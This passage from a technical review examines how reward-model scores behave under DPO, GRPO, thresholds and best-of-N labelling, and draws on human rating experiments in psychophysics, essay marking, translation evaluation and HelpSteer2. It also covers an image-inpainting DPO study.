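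DPO's own score, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is zero for an output whose probability training leaves unchanged, but this zero doesn't supply the missing constant. The probabilities of all outputs for a prompt sum to 1, so if some become less probable, others must become more probable, and those get positive scores even when every answer to that prompt is bad.

### Removing the unit with GRPO

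Group Relative Policy Optimisation, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt and replaces each reward with

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Subtracting the group's mean removes any offset, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the unit. In the two-prompt example, prompt A's scores of 2.1 and 0.4 become +1 and −1, as do prompt B's scores of −1.0 and −3.0. *SetGRPO* (2026) tested this directly by applying four combinations of shifting and positive rescaling to frozen groups of outputs, and found no systematic change in the training coefficients. *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) notes that such relative scoring suits reward models, because they learn from outputs ranked against others for the same question.

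When a group contains two outputs with different scores, GRPO's normalization preserves only their order. In larger groups, it also preserves the relative spacing. Scores of 0, 5 and 10 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while 0, 1 and 10 become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41. Training therefore neither encourages nor discourages the middle output in the first group, but discourages it in the second. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes more generally that GRPO removes only the effects of shifting and rescaling the reward, not those of nonlinear changes.

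A nonlinear step before the normalisation can even bring the offset back. Zhang and colleagues used their reasoning score in GRPO by giving wrong answers a reward of 0 and correct ones a reward of

$$0.8 + 0.2\,\sigma(r_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the score of the reasoning trace. Two correct answers with trace scores of 1 and −1 get rewards of 0.946 and 0.854. Add 5 to both trace scores and the rewards become 0.9995 and 0.9964, because the logistic function is nearly flat up there. In a group of three with one wrong answer, the normalised gap between the two correct answers falls from 0.22 to 0.007. A prompt offset that Bradley-Terry training leaves free would thus decide whether GRPO pays any attention to the quality of the reasoning. Their experiments still improved on training with correctness alone, so the offsets can't have been ruinous in practice, but the formula gives no protection against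 them.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in spread between prompts, some of which are real. Four equally good answers might score 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00 through noise alone. GRPO turns these scores into 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, the same values it would produce from 0, 10, −10 and 0. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes this amplification of noise and reports that, with a Bradley-Terry style reward, leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of the trained model's outputs.

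In forecasting, the lost information affected how confident a model became. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports training a language model to assign probabilities to future events, with rewards that are highest on average when it states them honestly. Runs that differed only in whether they divided by the standard deviation picked the right outcome about equally often. But the model trained with the division stated worse probabilities, mostly because it was overconfident.

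Ge and colleagues, however, argue that dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards works as an automatic step size. They prove that it speeds up convergence, assuming among other things that prompts interfere little with one another. In their setting, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0. The standard deviation is then 0.5 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 0.1 for one it solves 99% of the time, so the division multiplies the first prompt's update by 2 and the second's by about 10. On mathematics problems, dividing beat the alternatives for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically clear difference for one with 7 billion.

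*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the spread, and DAPO, which changes which groups contribute to training. Without the division, scores keep their original unit, including whatever part of it came from the labellers' consistency.

### Thresholds and comparisons across prompts

A threshold compares a score with a fixed number, so any offset that the prompt adds to the score doesn't cancel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score isn't a probability that the response is correct. It recommends converting scores into probabilities in a separate calibration step before using them to block unsafe outputs or choose which model handles a request. Keeping the top 30% of a whole collection has the same weakness, since it applies a threshold whose position depends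 on all the scores.

How badly this turns out depends on what the free offsets contain. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four responses per prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models each selected the top 30% of the responses. The selected sets had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for a selection based on the human ratings. The raw scores were useful across prompts, as one would hope from networks that use the same weights for every prompt.

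They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This preserves the ranking of responses within each prompt, but the average rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33. The subtraction had removed the prompt-level part of the scores, which contained information about quality.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split each model's shortfall from the ideal selection into two parts. Misordering responses within prompts accounted for 0.04 to 0.06 points, while keeping too many responses from some prompts and too few from others accounted for 0.36 to 0.48. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, people's average ratings hardly varied between prompts beyond what chance would produce, yet 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores lay between prompts. When the researchers set a threshold to keep 30% of the responses to one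 half of the HelpSteer prompts, it kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half but, for five of the six models, 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. A threshold may therefore keep about the intended share of responses to similar prompts, but a developer can't count on that for a new dataset.

### Comparing two systems

Giving two systems the same prompts solves the offset problem, because each prompt's offset adds the same amount to both averages. It doesn't solve the problem of unequal units, as halving prompt B's scores showed. Counting wins avoids both problems but ignores how large each win was. In the two-prompt example, each system wins one prompt under every version of the scores.

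If the two systems answer different prompts, the offsets no longer cancel in the averages. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five language models different mixes of prompts in 20 arrangements and ranked the models by average reward. The ranking differed from the one on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the 20 arrangements, depending on the reward model.

| Use of the scores | Add an offset to one prompt | Rescale one prompt | Any change that keeps the order within prompts |
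|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection | Same | Same | Same |
| Best-versus-worst pairs | Same | Same | Same |
| Win count on the same prompts | Same | Same | Same |
| GRPO's normalised rewards | Same | Same | Can change |
| Policy gradient without normalisation | Same on average | Changes the prompt's weight | Can change |
| Best system under a drift penalty | Same | Changes how far it drifts | Can change |
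| Difference in mean score, same prompts | Same | Can reverse | Can reverse |
| Difference in mean score, different prompts | Can reverse | Can reverse | Can reverse |
| Top fraction kept across prompts | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| One threshold for all prompts | Can change | Can change | Can change |

### Why a weak ranker can still label data

A reward model can also rank outputs for the same prompt poorly. This is a separate failure from a missing zero or an unequal unit, and none of these invariances helps with it. The model's labels can still be good enough to train on if the developer picks the pairs well.

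Assume that scores and true quality both follow a normal curve within a prompt, with a correlation of 0.27. That is weak, as the score then accounts for only about 7% of the variation in quality. Measuring both in standard deviations, quality is 0.27 times the score plus an unrelated error. If two outputs differ in score by $d$, the chance that the higher-scoring one is really better is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.27\,d}{\sqrt{2\,(1-0.27^2)}}\right) \approx \Phi(0.198\,d)$$

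where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. For a pair picked at random, averaging over all possible gaps gives

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.27)}{\pi} \approx 0.59$$

so the reward model orders 59% of random pairs correctly, not much better than a coin.

However, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 16 candidates differ in score by 3.53 standard deviations on average. With that gap, the first formula implies that the same reward model labels 76% of best-versus-worst pairs correctly, and allowing for variation in the gap barely changes the result. The figure would be 66% with four candidates and 82% with 64.

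The same score is still a poor grade. The highest-scoring output of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in score but only 0.48 above it in quality, and in about 31% of batches it is worse than the average output for its prompt. DPO can still get a correct label from such a batch, because the lowest-scoring output may be even worse.

The calculation assumes normal distributions. If the scoring errors have a much longer tail than quality does, the highest scores in a large batch will mostly come from large errors, and generating more candidates will stop helping.

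### Random errors average out, shared bias doesn't

Training can learn from labels that are wrong 24% of the time because it combines many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs in which the better output is the one without invented facts. If each label has a 76% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 760 will favour accuracy and 240 will favour invention. The standard deviation of that count is about 14, so a majority for invention is virtually impossible. Random pairs, with 59% of labels right, would also produce the correct majority, but by a smaller margin. Matching the 1,000 pairs' distance from a tie, measured in standard deviations, would take about 11,000 random pairs.

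Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees well enough with noisy annotations will, with high probability, also agree with the order of the true rewards. The theorem requires that annotators, despite their errors, are still more likely to prefer the better output.

That condition fails when the errors share a cause. Suppose a reward model scores a padded answer above a short, accurate one 60% of the time. A thousand such pairs contain about 600 wrong labels, and 100,000 pairs contain about 60,000. Adding more pairs makes a system trained on them more certain to learn padding. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), detail and politeness can have the same effect as length if they are common among the preferred responses that a reward model learned from.

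Taking the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs in a batch as winner and loser amplifies the score's bias along with quality. Suppose the score correlates at 0.27 with quality and 0.5 with length, and length is unrelated to quality. In a batch of 16, the winner then exceeds the loser by an average of 0.95 standard deviations in quality and 1.77 in length. Three-quarters of the labels are right, but the most visible difference between winners and losers is still length.

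### What best-of-N data teaches a reward model

Developers also use best-of-N pairs to train new reward models. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what the new models' scores mean, assuming an idealised judge that always identifies the best of N outputs.

They build on a result from their earlier paper, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). If chosen and rejected outputs come independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$, the Bradley-Terry model fits the data exactly, and the reward it learns is

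$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

An output's score reflects how much more often it appears as a winner than as a loser. The prompt offset $c(x)$ can still take any value.

In the simplest best-of-N version, the winner is the best of N draws from a base model and the loser is a separate draw from the same model. Let $F$ be the share of the base model's outputs that are no better than $y$, and $F^-$ the share that are strictly worse. The best of N is $y$ exactly when all N draws are no better than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself, which has probability $F^N - (F^-)^N$. When any single output is rare, this is close to $N F^{N-1}$ times the output's base probability, and the learned reward simplifies to

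$$r(x,y) \approx (N-1)\log F(x,y) + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

If the loser is instead the worst of another N draws, the reward becomes $(N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$ plus a constant. Here are the resulting scores for outputs at different positions in the base model's range, setting the median output to zero for each recipe:

| Position among the base model's outputs | Best of 4 against a random draw | Best of 16 against a random draw | Best of 16 against worst of 16 |
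|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −4.8 | −24.1 | −33.0 |
| 50th percentile | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 1.8 | 8.8 | 33.0 |
| 99th percentile | 2.0 | 10.2 | 68.9 |

All three recipes rank the outputs correctly, as Pukdee and colleagues prove in general. But the gaps between scores depend on the recipe. Moving from the 90th to the 99th percentile adds 1.4 points in one column and 36 in another, though the outputs and the improvement are the same. The formulas use only an output's rank among the other outputs, not its amount of true quality.

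This undercuts the interval reading of Bradley-Terry gaps, which relies on labellers making more mistakes when comparing outputs of similar quality. The idealised judge makes no mistakes, and all the randomness comes from which outputs the base model produced. A large gap between two outputs therefore means that many of the base model's outputs rank between them, whether or not the two differ much in quality.

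It also makes the reward a poor grade, apart from the problem of the free offset, because positions are relative to each prompt's own outputs. Even if a developer could set every prompt's constant to the same value, the median answer to a question the base model always gets right would score the same as the median answer to one it always gets wrong.

Developers usually take the loser from the same N candidates as the winner, choosing either a random one or the worst. The winner is then truly better in every pair, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so no finite scores minimize the loss unless the scores are limited. Pukdee and colleagues show that for reward models with bounded scores, the learned gaps approach those of the simpler recipes as N grows. The difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$ when the loser is a random candidate and exponentially when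 it is the worst one.

Raising N has competing effects on how much data the training needs. It widens the gaps between learned scores, so small estimation errors are less likely to put two outputs in the wrong order. But it also narrows the range of outputs that appear in the data. With a large N, the best output wins nearly every pair, and in the best-versus-worst recipe nearly every pair is the same two outputs, so outputs in the middle of the range are rarely compared with anything.

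Pukdee and colleagues tested this with synthetic data and with responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On the synthetic data, large N gave better results when there were few pairs. From about 8,000 pairs on, N = 2 did as well or better, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On the Llama responses, large N again helped when data was scarce. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required generating twice as many responses. With more data, small N matched large N but never beat it. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, served as the perfect judge for the Llama responses, so accuracy meant agreement with that model. A new reward model trained this way learns its judge's ranking, including the judge's mistakes.

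The formulas also predict that a reward model will best distinguish two outputs when the base model produces many others of intermediate quality. For a safety dataset, where the important comparisons are between harmful and acceptable responses, the team varied the mix of response quality among the training candidates. Adding more low-scoring responses improved the new reward model's accuracy. Adding more high-scoring ones substantially reduced it, because hardly any of them fell between harmful and acceptable.

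## Experiments on people: comparing and rating

The usual argument for collecting comparisons is that people are better at comparing than at grading, which experiments can test. This claim is separate from the mathematical point that comparisons contain less information about level, which would hold even for a judge who never made a mistake.

### Telling tones apart and naming them

In an absolute identification experiment, a person learns a number for each of several tones, then hears one tone at a time and tries to give its number. The experimenter usually announces the right answer after each response. Miller (1956) reviewed the early results in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. In Pollack's experiment, which used tones from 100 to 8,000 cycles per second, listeners made no mistakes when there were two or three different tones, few when there were four, and many when there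 were five or more.

Miller expressed such results in bits. Naming one of $N$ equally likely tones without error conveys $\log_2 N$ bits, so a choice among two tones gives one bit, among four tones two bits and among eight tones three. As Pollack added tones, the information in the answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, as much as a listener would convey by naming six tones perfectly. Miller collected similar limits for other senses:

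| What people judged | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of water | 1.9 | 4 |
| Size of a square | 2.2 | 5 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Pitch and loudness together | 3.1 | 9 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | 10 |
| Position of a dot in a square | 4.6 | 24 |

Across the experiments on judging a single quality, people could distinguish about 6.5 categories on average, or 2.6 bits. Offering more numbers to choose from didn't help. In one version of the pointer experiment people could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in another they could use only the positions that occurred, but the limit was about the same in both. Miller remarked that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales because they suspected that finer categories add little.

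Poor hearing doesn't explain the limit. Changing the range of Pollack's frequencies by a factor of about 20 barely affected the limit, and a listener who can name five high tones in one series and five low tones in another can't name all ten in a combined series. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) describes an experiment in which people told two neighbouring items apart almost perfectly when those were the only items in the set, but did considerably worse on the same two within a longer series. The paper also cites the psychologist Donald Laming's finding that people's numerical estimates of a magnitude vary about 100 times as much as their threshold discriminations of the same stimuli.

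People compare simple stimuli far more precisely than they name them, but each comparison conveys less information. Choosing the louder of two tones gives at most one bit. Naming six tones takes six answers, while ordering six unlabelled tones can take ten comparisons, and the order still doesn't show where the six lie within a wider range.

### How the previous item changes the answer

People's answers also depend on what they have just heard. They tend to judge a tone as closer in loudness to the previous one than it is, so they overestimate a quiet tone that follows a loud one. Psychologists call this assimilation. Items two or more steps back have a smaller effect in the opposite direction, called contrast. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment that had failed to find strong effects of order.

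Ward and Lockhead showed in 1971 that these effects don't require a stimulus. They asked people to guess a number with nothing to see or hear, and announced a "correct" answer each time. The guesses leaned towards the last announced answer.

In 1982 Luce and colleagues varied the order of a set of loudness levels while playing each level equally often. Listeners confused neighbouring levels least when each tone was at the same level as the one before or one step away. The previous tone apparently served as a reference point, and it worked best when it was close in loudness.

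Sorting items into two categories is the laboratory task most like applying a pass mark. Stewart, Brown and Chater found strong order effects there too, in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*. In a related experiment by Stewart and Brown, people sorted tones into low and high, which would have been trivial for anyone who could remember the boundary. Accuracy was high only when the previous tone determined the correct category, as when a tone was lower than one the listener already knew to be low.

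### Whether people keep reference points in memory

Stevens, who drew up the scale types, had more faith in people's numbers. In his method of magnitude estimation, a listener gives the first tone a number and then numbers later tones in proportion, so a tone that sounds twice as loud gets twice the number. Averages over many answers follow a power law:

$$\text{number} = k \times \text{intensity}^{\,a}$$

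For loudness, $a$ is about 0.3, so a tone with ten times the physical intensity gets about twice the number. People could hardly produce such a regular curve if they could judge only which tone was louder. But assimilation occurs in magnitude estimation too, and Stevens shuffled the order of the tones and averaged over many trials, which hides the influence of the previous tone on each answer. An average of many ratings can therefore be orderly even when no single rating is very reliable. The constant $k$ also depends on the number the listener happened to start with, so the method measures ratios but can't establish how loud is too loud.

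Laming took the opposite view. The education writer Didau quotes him as saying that "All judgements are comparisons of one thing with another" and that comparisons are "little better than ordinal". In Laming's model, a person comparing an item with the previous one can tell only whether the two match, differ somewhat or differ a lot, and in which direction.

Stewart and colleagues developed a more detailed version, the relative judgement model. A listener starts from the announced number of the previous tone and adds the perceived difference between that tone and the present one. Leftover impressions of earlier differences contaminate this perceived difference. For evenly spaced tones, and keeping only the latest leftover, the average answer is

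$$R_n = F_{n-1} + (S_n - S_{n-1}) + \alpha\,(S_{n-1} - S_{n-2})$$

Here $S_n$ is the correct number for the present tone, $F_{n-1}$ is the number announced after the previous tone, and $\alpha$ is a fraction. Suppose the last three tones were numbers 2, 7 and then 5, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The listener's average answer to the third is $7 + (5 - 7) + 0.2 \times (7 - 2) = 6$. The error is towards the previous tone and away from the one before it, as in the experiments. The full model adds noise when the listener turns the result into one of the available numbers. Since this noise doesn't come from hearing, spacing the tones further apart doesn't reduce it.

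In this model, the level comes entirely from the announced answers. A grader who never learned the right answers could base each grade only on their own last one, so errors could accumulate.

An experiment by Stewart and Chater supports the relative view. They played sounds at eight loudness levels, each randomly a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed from one item to the next, the previous item influenced the answer less, yet accuracy fell. If the previous item were only biasing an absolute judgement, weakening its influence should have made people more accurate.

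Other results are hard to explain unless people have some lasting memory of magnitude. When Ward and Lockhead shifted the loudness of a whole set of sounds from one day to the next, people's answers were biased towards the previous day's numbering. Stewart and colleagues accept that such memories may exist but think they may be too vague to support identification.

In *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, Guest, Adelman and Kent asked people to do the step the relative model depends on. Sixteen students saw lines of eight different lengths, one at a time, and reported how many sizes separated each line from the one before. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. When a line was the same length as the last one, they correctly answered zero only 35% of the time, and on the largest jumps they did no better than chance. A different group was much more accurate at naming lines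 of this kind. Guest and colleagues conclude that people probably compare each line with a stored memory of the whole set, but they admit that an unconscious comparison might work better than the deliberate one they tested. Their participants also learned only the size of each jump, not which line they had seen.

Brown, Marley and colleagues combine the two views in *An Integrated Model of Choices and Response Times in Absolute Identification*. Their model uses both recent items and a longer-term memory of the set. According to Guest and colleagues, it accounts for more of the experimental findings than its rivals do. Stewart, who defends the relative view, concedes in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the relative model underestimates people's accuracy after large jumps. In *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, Stewart and Matthews accept that judging unevenly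 spaced items requires long-term knowledge of the categories, but argue that people needn't store a direct link from each magnitude to its label.

Neither side thinks people have an accurate, steady internal scale. The dispute matters for grading because if people do have stored reference points, training and worked examples could strengthen them.

### From tones to essays

Miller warned that the limit of about seven categories applies only to items that differ in one respect. People can recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of words, which differ in many respects. Essays do too, so Pollack's results with tones don't show that an examiner can distinguish only six levels of essay quality. But judging more attributes adds less information than their separate limits suggest. Pitch and loudness judged together gave 3.1 bits, while their separate limits add up to 4.8 bits. An examiner must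 also combine all of an essay's attributes into one grade, which no listener in these experiments had to do.

A labeller can check a date or a sum in an answer without recalling any other answer, but a listener judging how loud a tone is has only memory to compare it with. Laboratory results on tones are therefore a better guide to ratings of style or overall helpfulness than to ratings of factual accuracy.

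People also compare texts less precisely than tones. Listeners can tell neighbouring tones apart almost perfectly in a pair, whereas InstructGPT's labellers agreed on the better output only about 73% of the time. The big advantage that comparing had over naming in the laboratory may therefore be much smaller for essays. Order effects seem more likely to carry over, because labellers also judge items one after another, usually without being told the right grade after each one.

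### Marking school essays by comparison

Examiners in England normally mark an essay against a written scheme that describes several levels of performance. In comparative judgement, they instead pick the better essay in each pair, and a Bradley-Terry model converts their choices into scores. Supporters have reported very high reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 when 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays.

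Their method was adaptive, meaning that software used earlier results to pair essays that seemed close in quality. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that this can inflate the reliability figure substantially, and that even random data can give values above 0.8. Suppose judges toss a coin for every pair. With random pairing, an essay that wins its first few comparisons soon loses some to essays with high and low scores, and its own score drifts back to the middle. With adaptive pairing, it is compared with other early winners and wins about half the time. The model predicts this result for two strong essays, so the essay's score stays high.

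Benton and Gallacher found the same inflation in real judgements of 150 English essays (*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, 2018). The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairs and 0.72 with random pairs, yet the scores from random pairs correlated better with the students' results in other English assessments.

Benton and Gallacher then tested whether comparative judgement works because judges compare essays. Seventeen examiners had marked all 150 essays in the ordinary way. For each pair in the random-pairs study, Benton and Gallacher replaced the judge's choice with whichever essay one of these examiners had given more marks, breaking ties at random. They analysed these artificial comparisons in the same way as the real ones, and the resulting scores predicted students' other results about as well.

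Comparative judgement predicted those results better than one examiner's raw marks. But adjusting each examiner's marks for average severity and spread removed all of the advantage when pairs were chosen adaptively, and nearly half when they were chosen at random. An examiner who is two marks too strict is equally strict on both essays in a pair, so comparison makes the same correction automatically. The rest of the advantage seems to come from pooling about 13 judgements of each essay. This is one set of essays on one question, but it is direct evidence against the idea that examiners judge quality more accurately when they compare.

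Comparing was faster, however. Each comparison took 3.5 minutes and counted towards two essays, while the examiners' estimates imply that marking one essay took about 7 minutes. At 13.4 judgements per essay, comparison takes about 23 minutes of labour per essay and repeated marking about 94. Marking an essay once takes only about 7 minutes, which is why exam boards haven't switched to comparison.

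Scores corrected for severity don't show whether an essay deserves to pass, whereas marking keeps a connection to a standard. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, explain that exam boards slip essays already marked by senior examiners into other markers' piles, to check each marker against a known standard. They also devised a faster method in which examiners choose a level from the mark scheme without choosing an exact mark within it. Earlier research that they cite found that this loses little information, much as one would expect from Miller's remark about seven-point scales. The method could make it practical to collect several judgements per essay while keeping the written standard.

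### Translations and political texts

The organisers of WMT, the main annual competition in machine translation, first asked people to rate translations on five-point scales for fluency and for preserving the meaning. Raters agreed poorly, so from 2008 the organisers relied on people ranking several systems' translations of the same sentence. Rankings couldn't show whether translation was improving from year to year, because people compared each year's systems only with one another. In 2017 the organisers returned to ratings, this time from 0 to 100, and adjusted each one by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores.

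That adjustment resembles the one Benton and Gallacher applied to examiners, and it has the same side effect. A score of zero means "average for this rater", which is useful for comparing systems but doesn't show whether a translation is good. More recently, WMT has also had annotators mark individual errors and their severity, so the score of a translation with no marked errors can be interpreted without reference to the rater's other scores.

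Researchers who measure political texts have mostly favoured comparisons. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which comparisons by human coders ranked texts more robustly than direct ratings did. As with the essays, the scores pool many judgements. In the paper's three human-labelled datasets, which cover fear of immigration, negative campaign advertisements and grandstanding in Congress, each text appears in an average of 20 to 38 comparisons. Some of the robustness may come from having so many judgements, so a fair test would put as much labour into ratings.

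### The same chatbot answers rated and compared

For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers. Three to five annotators read each prompt with two responses. They rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

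The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. The correlation would probably have been lower if separate groups of annotators had given the two labels. Here the same people gave both, and they rated each response with the other in view.

In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer. This can happen when both answers deserve a 3 but one is a little clearer. Conversely, in 7.4% of samples, the ratings differed by at least a point but the average preference was zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to annotators disagreeing, so that their preferences cancelled out.

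They measured agreement between annotators with a statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and that penalises large disagreements most. It was 0.489 for the raw preferences. The team then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, which raised it to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs with an average preference of zero raised it to 0.878. The figure for helpfulness ratings was 0.791. These figures are only weak evidence that people compare answers more reliably than they rate them, because discarding disagreements automatically raises agreement, and the last step removed the pairs that were hardest to compare.

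Comparing responses didn't remove a possible order effect either. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and their helpfulness ratings favoured the second by a similar margin. Better models may have written more of the second responses, or people may favour what they read last.

To find out which labels make better training data, the team trained two kinds of reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A regression model learns to predict the rating itself, and its loss is the squared error. The others used the Bradley-Terry loss, either in its ordinary form or with the strength of preference, $m$, which runs from 1 to 3. The strength can enter as a margin or as a weight:

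$$\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m) \qquad \text{weight: } -m\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the winner and loser. Suppose annotators called the winner much better, so $m = 3$, and the model scores it 1 point higher than the loser. The loss is 2.13 in the margin version and 0.94 in the weighted version, so the margin version penalizes the model heavily even though it ranked the pair correctly.

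The test was accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

| Training labels and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0 |
| All five ratings, regression | 92.4 |
| Preferences, ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences, strength as margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences, strength as weight | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |
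| Regression on helpfulness, then pairs made from ratings | 92.9 |
| Weighted preferences, then regression on helpfulness | 92.2 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on preferences alone scored 0.3 points apart on RewardBench. The team used RewardBench scores to choose the learning rate and saved version of each model, so a gap that small means little. Ratings did just as well as preferences even though RewardBench tests ranking within a prompt, which suits training on comparisons.

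Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Starting from the regression model and continuing with real preferences raised the score to 93.7, while continuing with pairs derived from the ratings didn't raise it. The preferences evidently contained distinctions absent from the five-point ratings. DPO training gave a similar result. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers with a rival's, the chatbot started at 38.1 and scored 40.4 after training on real preferences, but 32.6 after training on pairs made from ratings. On Arena Hard, a harder test of the same kind, both versions scored below the starting model.

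The models differed most in what their scores meant. The regression model's scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful, so people can check whether the model applies them correctly. The team made its best reward model by giving this regression model Bradley-Terry training and then exaggerating the resulting changes to its weights. This brought its RewardBench score to 94.1, but the scores it gave to RewardBench responses now ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the worse of its pair as the better. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering data by a fixed threshold, and say that Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful only when compared with those of other responses to the same prompt.

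Besides comparing responses, the annotators had made one kind of absolute judgement, rejecting both responses when neither was any good. The guidelines give the example of a question asking what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response says 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving. The team excluded these rejections from the preference data, so the Bradley-Terry models were not trained on them.

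## Training experiments on images

In their inpainting study, Shen and colleagues tested how well reward models choose training pairs and how well they judge the result. The study gives fairly good evidence that many of these reward models can pick useful pairs, but much weaker evidence about which of them can grade outputs.

### How the scorers produce a number

Three of the nine scorers in the study were not trained on people's choices between images. CLIPScore uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers. CLIP was trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists, and CLIPScore measures how similar an image's list is to its prompt's list. The Perception Encoder score works the same way with a newer network. VQAScore uses a model that answers questions about pictures, and the score is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked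 whether the picture shows what the prompt describes.

The Aesthetic score comes from a small network on top of CLIP that predicts how attractive people will find an image, without reading the prompt. UnifiedReward is a vision-language model fine-tuned to write out scores. The other four learned from human choices between images made for the same prompt:

| Scorer | Starting model | Human comparisons used in training |
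|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP, an image-and-text model | 137,000 |
| PickScore | CLIP | Over 500,000 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | 1.5 million |

The comparisons came from different people and prompts. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) explains that PickScore's comparisons came from a website where users typed their own prompts and picked one of two images, while the makers of HPSv2 used ChatGPT to strip many of its prompts of words that trigger a particular style. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), PickScore mostly tracks how attractive an image is, while ImageReward gives more weight to whether it matches the prompt.

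HPSv3 also allows for uncertain labels. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, had 9 to 19 people judge each pair they collected for annotation, and trained on those where agreement was high. Their model gives each image a bell curve of possible scores, with a mean $\mu$ and a width $s$, and averages the Bradley-Terry formula over both curves:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \iint \sigma(r_A - r_B)\, \mathcal{N}(r_A; \mu_A, s_A)\, \mathcal{N}(r_B; \mu_B, s_B)\, dr_A\, dr_B$$

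The prompt offset still cancels, so HPSv3's training leaves it free too.

### The inpainting experiment

Shen and colleagues trained two inpainting systems of different designs, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. For each masked picture and prompt in the training set, each system produced 16 candidates from different random starting points. A scorer rated all 16, and the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates became a preference pair for DPO. The team repeated this with each scorer and kept the other training settings the same.

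These systems don't readily give a probability for a finished picture, which DPO needs. The usual substitute is the error the system makes when it tries to remove noise that has been added to the picture. Writing $L$ for that error, with $w$ for the winner, $l$ for the loser and "ref" for the frozen copy, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(L^w - L^w_{\text{ref}}) - (L^l - L^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

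The loss falls when the system gets better at reconstructing the winner, relative to the frozen copy. It also falls when the system gets worse at reconstructing the loser, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee that new pictures will look more like the winners.

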